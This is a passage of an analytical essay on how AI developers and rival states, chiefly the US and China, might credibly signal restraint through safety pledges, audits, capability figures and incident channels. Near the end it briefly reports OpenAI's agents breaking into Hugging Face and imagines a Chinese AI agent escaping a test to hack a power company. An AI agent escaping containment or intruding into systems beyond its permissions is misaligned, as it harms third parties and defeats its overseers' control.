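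On 23 September Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down. His promise went further than Amodei's appeal because it didn't obviously depend on what others did. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how fast it would have gone otherwise, so a rival can't easily tell a deliberate slowdown from one caused by a difficult project or a shortage of chips. Altman could have made the promise more informative by naming a training run that OpenAI would postpone and letting an outside evaluator confirm the delay.

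### A standards body and a White House accord

The planned body's working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Hassabis had proposed a similar one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. He wanted it to test the most powerful systems before release and be funded mostly by the industry.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. They went ahead without it, hoping to launch a joint safety group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the group would set standards for testing models, reporting safety incidents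 and certifying outside auditors. It does not appear to have opened by early December, and its founders had not said how it would enforce its rules.

The value of the incident-reporting rules will depend largely on enforcement. FINRA can fine its members or expel them, and American law requires most brokerage firms to belong. Peer pressure at INPO worked partly because members knew that a regulator could shut their plants. If an AI company could leave the new body without penalty, or keep quiet about an incident without much fear of discovery, an exploiter would join and report only what would come out anyway. If the body had the right to inspect internal records, an exploiter would have more to lose by joining, and membership would give the other members stronger evidence of cooperative intent.

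On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) calls the accord a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls.

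The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

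The dates are an improvement, because rivals will know within weeks whether a company has missed one. But hiring an auditor is cheap for companies of this size, and the auditors don't have to finish by any set date, so a company that intended to exploit the others could still meet every deadline. The audits would become informative if auditors could see unreleased models and tell the other signatories what they found.

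Further pledges followed on 4 December, when Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies endorsed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible development that grew out of a meeting called by King Charles III (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, 2026). Such broad principles may help companies agree on aims, but a rival would struggle to show that anyone had broken them.

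### Figures on automated research

Some companies have also begun to publish figures on how far AI has automated their own research. A rival might care more about these figures than about any safety document, because a developer whose AI speeds up its research could quickly get far ahead.

In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, that its agents had completed an estimated 46% of their research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind had reported in October that it saw no significant speed-up in its own progress and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

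Capability figures can distinguish cooperative developers from exploiters only if rivals can check them. Rivals can't check these, because each company chose its own tasks and did its own measuring. An exploiter that hoped to surprise its rivals would report slow progress, so Google DeepMind's reassuring figures are the ones rivals should most want to verify. OpenAI reported fast progress, which would be an odd way to hide a lead, but fast progress also appeals to investors and recruits.

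Google DeepMind's message soon became less clear. In an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the company, called AI's help in building newer AI a major factor in its recent gains. He may have meant a different kind of progress from that described in the October report, but a rival reassured by the report would have had reason to reconsider.

### A proposed limit and a reply

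On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better prediction. A tester shows the model a passage one word at a time and records the probability it gave to each word that came next. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If a model gives three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

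A shared measure would help companies check whether a rival was keeping to the limit. A neutral tester could run every company's model on the same secret text and report one number for each, without learning how any of the models worked.

Four days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's own perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. He also objected to the measure, arguing that it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error on tasks. It can make the model much better at writing software or carrying out plans without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer could stay within a perplexity limit and still race to build more capable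 models.

Kaplan's objections also reduce the value of the figures as a signal. If perplexity reveals little about what a model can do, Anthropic gave away little by publishing it. The reply was more useful for coordination, because OpenAI learned from it that a competitor was willing to discuss a limit and which part of the proposal that competitor wouldn't accept. Even a message that gives up nothing can achieve that much when both sides want a deal. A result on a measure that Kaplan did consider revealing, confirmed by an outside tester, would have been a stronger signal.

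### Promises compared with conduct

Companies' record on earlier promises gives reason for caution. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used public disclosures to score 16 companies on eight commitments they had made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 53%. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

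A company with a low score may still have kept its word by protecting its weights well and saying nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. But rivals can't distinguish such a company from one that did nothing, so the commitment gave them little to rely on.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in December 2025. Part of the fall came from changes the researchers made to the questions and the list of companies between editions. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14. IBM was not competing to build the most powerful models, so it had less to lose from openness, and its high score is weak evidence of what a company in the lead would do.

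Breaking a promise has also had few consequences. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and took about three weeks to publish even a brief safety document. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of violating commitments it had made at an international summit in Seoul. Google maintained that it was honouring them, and faced no obvious penalty.

According to Axios, the New York legislator Alex Bores told followers in September that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state bills that would require outside audits, including one in Massachusetts. OpenAI has supported federal legislation, and a company could sincerely prefer one national rule to many state ones. Still, a company that resists compulsory audits and then volunteers for one on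 its own terms keeps control over what its rivals can check.

The most telling case is Anthropic's withdrawal of a promise to pause training. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the company promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their abilities. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Kaplan told TIME that stopping would not have helped anyone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The company also argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. It instead promised regular risk reports and said it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading AI development and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

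The reasons Anthropic gave for dropping its pledge are the ones a trustworthy developer would have, since such a developer wants to hold back only if its rivals do too. They also fit Amodei's call seven months later for everyone to slow down together. But an exploiter would also have dropped the pledge, for different reasons, and could have given the same explanation, so the withdrawal is weak evidence of whether Anthropic is trustworthy.

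Anthropic's policy change is stronger evidence about this kind of pledge. The company had tried to bind itself with a policy that it could rewrite, and when it did so because the policy had become inconvenient, the main consequence was criticism. The new condition is harder to check than the old one because it depends on whether Anthropic believes it is ahead, which only Anthropic can decide. A competitor that wants Anthropic to hold back now has to offer restraint that Anthropic can verify.

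## Can rival states show restraint by sharing AI safety information?

A state that won the AI race could do more than take customers, as a winning company could. It might be able to disarm its rivals or overthrow their governments. Rival states therefore need to know what the others would do if they won, as well as whether they are developing AI at a safe pace. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would leave them alone even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way in every domain indefinitely. They aren't sure such an advantage is possible. But a government that feared one might attack before the United States could obtain it, so reassurance would serve American interests too.

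### Power shift and type shift

A state's conduct while others can punish it may not predict its conduct once they can't. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. The United States might respect a rival's sovereignty today only because the penalty for violating it is too large. That penalty could also become trivial if AI made the country many times richer.

The type shift problem is that intentions can change. Jervis warned that leaders can't bind their successors, but the same president may also want more as more becomes possible. Nobody has ever held this much power, so a rival has no record from which to judge how anyone would use it.

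In this model, a leading state sends a signal, and its rival then decides whether to attack. Each side loses c in a war. If the rival doesn't attack, the leader gains a decisive advantage and can use it against the rival, who would then lose V, which is greater than c. An aggressive leader gains G from using the advantage, while a restrained leader gains nothing. Illustrative values are c = 10, V = 100 and G = 40.

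A restrained leader would accept a loss of up to 10 to prevent a war. An aggressive leader would accept a loss of up to 50, because it would avoid the war and gain another 40 later. Sunk costs therefore can't show which type a leader is, since any cost high enough to deter the aggressive leader would also deter the restrained one. Installment costs fail for the same reason, because the leader bears them however it uses its power.

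Tied hands and reducible costs are more promising, because the leader suffers the loss only if it breaks its promise. A penalty of at least 40 would stop an aggressive leader from using its advantage. Both types of leader would accept the penalty to avoid a war, so the rival would be safer without learning which type it faced. The rival could tell the types apart only if, unusually, an aggressive leader would rather fight at once than hold a decisive advantage and leave it unused. Such a leader would reveal its intentions by refusing a penalty of 50 or more.

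A shift in power makes it hard to keep the penalty large enough. If growth cut the value of the assets at stake to a tenth, the leader would have to pledge assets worth 400 today to face a loss of 40 later. A good reputation might lose its value even faster, because a country that no longer needed allies or trading partners would have little reason to fear their disapproval.

Type shift most weakens signals that only reveal intentions. Suppose a rival is certain that a state's present leaders are restrained but sees a chance q that aggressive leaders will replace them before the state gains the advantage. The rival loses 100q on average if it holds back and 10 if it goes to war, so it will attack if q is above 10%. A large enough penalty would avoid this problem because it would deter the new leaders too.

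### Why uncertainty makes reassurance easier

These results assume that everyone expects the United States to gain a decisive advantage. Other governments may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States would gain it, or that the United States would use it against them. They may also expect any American lead to be temporary. Patell and Guest argue that these doubts make reassurance easier, because the United States only has to keep the overall risk below the level at which a rival would go to war.

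In the example, that level is 10%. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would then get it, and a 40% chance that it would use it aggressively. The risk is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 12%, so the rival would attack. Evidence that lowered the chance of aggression from 40% to 30% would cut the risk to 9% and prevent the war. If the rival were certain that the United States would gain the advantage, the same evidence would lower the risk from 40% to 30%, still above 10%, and the rival would attack anyway. A real war between nuclear powers might be almost as bad as defeat, which would make rivals less willing to attack than in this example.

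Modest signals, including shared safety information, are therefore most useful while the future is unclear. But some kinds of sharing could remove that uncertainty. Suppose the United States disclosed capability figures as a gesture of good faith, and the rival concluded that a decisive advantage was 90% likely to be possible and 90% likely to go to the Americans. The risk would then be 24%, even if the gesture had cut the chance of aggression to 30%. Patell and Guest raise a similar worry about stricter oversight of secret weapons programmes, which might reassure a rival but also suggest that AI-designed weapons were on the way.

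### Safety information as reassurance

Most safety research doesn't address a rival state's main fear. If the United States gave China a better method of keeping AI under human control, China would have more reason to believe that American systems would obey American orders. That wouldn't reassure China if it expected those orders to be hostile. Patell and Guest likewise think that spending on obedient models may be of limited value as a signal without a public promise of restraint, because developers and governments want such models anyway.

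Information about how a state's AI would treat other countries is more relevant. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how a developer wants its models to behave. If the United States then let a rival test whether those models refused to help plan an attack, the rival would learn more than it could from the document alone, but it would still have to worry about models it hadn't seen. Anyone with a model's weights can also cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse.

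Regular exchanges could help with type shift. A single disclosure reveals something about one set of leaders at one time, but a monthly exchange would show whether their successors were continuing the practice. Patell and Guest make this point about diplomacy, even though they regard private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk. If the exchanges stopped, that would warn the rival, though perhaps too late for it to respond.

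A company's openness may also affect trust between governments. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. Anyone who holds this view might see an American company's disclosure as a gesture from the US government, or its secrecy as part of a government plan.

### Commitments that go beyond sharing

Most of the proposals in *Demonstrating Restraint* would change what the United States could do, or would want to do, with a decisive advantage. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, and it could close the gaps that let presidents delay reporting covert action. The government could also give sensitive posts to people with a record of restraint, although a rival would have to trust that power wouldn't change them.

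The paper's escrow proposal is more ambitious. In an ordinary escrow, the United States could wait until it got its deposit back and attack the next day. Patell and Guest therefore suggest that it permanently keep a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control, and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. A sufficiently powerful United States might take them back by force, but it would have to do so at the same time as it attacked the rival.

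Other mechanisms would make an attack physically difficult. One example is an "active shield", a weapon that can fire only in response to aggression. To rely on one, a rival would have to be confident that nobody could tamper with it or fool its sensors, and that the United States had no large arsenal of ordinary weapons. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits today. Even if it did, a rival would need a way to check that it was complying.

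### Safety work that rivals could share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) examine four areas, including verification methods, in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They consider whether joint work in each area would advance dangerous AI abilities generally, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a rival the chance to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden flaw.

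| Area | What rivals might do | Main dangers | Difficulty of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Develop ways to confirm how much computing power a training run used | Exposing hardware or data-centre security; a hidden flaw that lets one side fake compliance | Lower |
| Protocols | Agree on what counts as an AI incident and who should hear of it | One side shaping standards to suit itself | Lower |
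| Infrastructure | Build testing software or a shared computing cluster | Using it to build more capable AI; tampering | Higher |
| Evaluations | Develop tests or run them together | Revealing how to get the most from a model, or what a state knows about cyberattacks | Higher |

Verification methods are easier to share because they can confirm a claim without revealing anything else, and protocols are easier to share because they mostly contain what both sides already know. The ranking has exceptions, since rivals could work together fairly safely on tests for false or biased answers, but a test of hacking ability would be much more sensitive. To reduce the risk of hidden flaws in verification tools, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing them openly and paying people who find flaws.

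The study compares the risks of cooperation and leaves its benefits to later work. Cooperation in the safest areas is probably the weakest evidence of intent. A state gives up very little by helping to define an AI incident, but it would give up a great deal by letting a rival test an unreleased model's hacking ability. The safer work could still make better signals possible. If two states had jointly built a reliable way to measure computing use, each could invite the other to check its computing use, and a state with a secret training programme would have a reason to refuse such checks.

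American and Chinese scientists already work together often. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner on American researchers' AI safety papers. These joint papers are weak evidence of either government's intentions, because scientists have their own reasons to collaborate.

### What the United States and China have agreed

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed on several confidence-building measures for AI, modest steps to prevent misunderstanding, but had published few details.

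| Measure | Progress |
|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to this in November 2024 |
| Regular talks on AI | Both governments announced them in September 2026 |
| Direct channel for reporting AI incidents | Both governments announced it in September 2026, without operating rules |
| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | American officials said in November 2026 that they expected one |
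| Human involvement in major military operations | American officials said in November 2026 that the two presidents had agreed to this |

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the incident channel to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September, in talks that left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The two governments had already held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, as Bucknall and colleagues note, but the September trade talks included their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Cooperation on AI may therefore be partly a way of protecting a trade deal, which makes it harder to interpret.

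Within a week both governments had announced the channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical statements from the two, but the White House's refers to "super intelligence" and China's to "AI". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence". The difference is trivial, but it shows how easily two governments can describe the same agreement differently.

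In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the countries to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

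A channel for reporting AI accidents could prevent a war without revealing whether either government is cooperative or hostile. Suppose a Chinese AI agent escaped from a test and broke into an American power company's computers. Even a hostile Chinese government would want Washington to know that this was an accident. But a government that had ordered the attack might also call it an accident. Suppose American officials initially put the chance of an accident at 30%, and China would send an alert after 80% of accidents and 20% of deliberate attacks. An alert would raise their estimate to 63%. If China also had to hand over the agent's records, and could fake convincing ones for only 5% of attacks, an alert with convincing records would raise it to 87%.

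A government also has to learn of an incident before it can warn anyone. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until about a week after the attack peaked, and no federal law required it to tell the government. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, the US government might have been unable to warn China for about a week or longer.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither country can see inside the other's command systems, so the promise is close to cheap talk, though it could help if each would automate only because it feared the other was doing so.

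### Would China reciprocate?

American sceptics doubt that China would share as much information as it received. They can point to Chinese companies' attempts to distil American models, and to China's record of cutting off contact when relations worsen. In February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In July 2024 China suspended arms-control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. An incident channel would be little use if China stopped answering it in a crisis.

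Even Bessent, who proposed the channel, warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. After Shenzhen, he said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American companies to keep their lead. AsiaOne also reports that the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips that week.

China says it wants to cooperate. In September it called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). In Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency's account in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump asked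 for more cooperation on "super intelligence" at the meeting but also opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The United States looks more reluctant than China in its public statements, but these are weak evidence of whether either side intends to cooperate. A country that is behind can gain from rules that slow the leader, whether or not it means to obey them. A leader may reject the same rules even if it would never abuse its position. The sceptics' evidence is also limited. China broke off contact in disputes over a balloon and Taiwan, but it might behave differently under an AI agreement that protected it from accidents. China would give stronger evidence of its intentions if it reported a serious accident at a Chinese company when foreigners would probably never have discovered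 the accident themselves.

The United States may gain from talks even if the sceptics are right. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argue the talks offer insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China can learn about the United States in the same way, so either country might attend without intending to cooperate.

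### China's export controls and Britain's compact

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or APIs. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

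Chinese scientists could therefore keep sharing published safety research, but they might need a licence to share unpublished work involving a listed technology, even to help a rival prevent an accident. American export rules also generally exempt published information. These exemptions protect useful research, but they make public sharing easier than private disclosure, which is usually better evidence of intent towards a particular rival. If China licensed a private exchange of valuable safety work, the licence would also be evidence of its intent, because officials would have approved the exchange knowing what they were giving up.

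Britain has proposed a broader agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, but Trump's opposition to global rules could make a binding agreement difficult. As with the companies' planned standards body, how much signing revealed about a country's intentions would depend mainly on whether inspectors could examine unreleased models and internal incident records.

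Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. Passing the law first would have been a costlier signal, because it would have bound developers in Britain before any other country agreed to bind its own.
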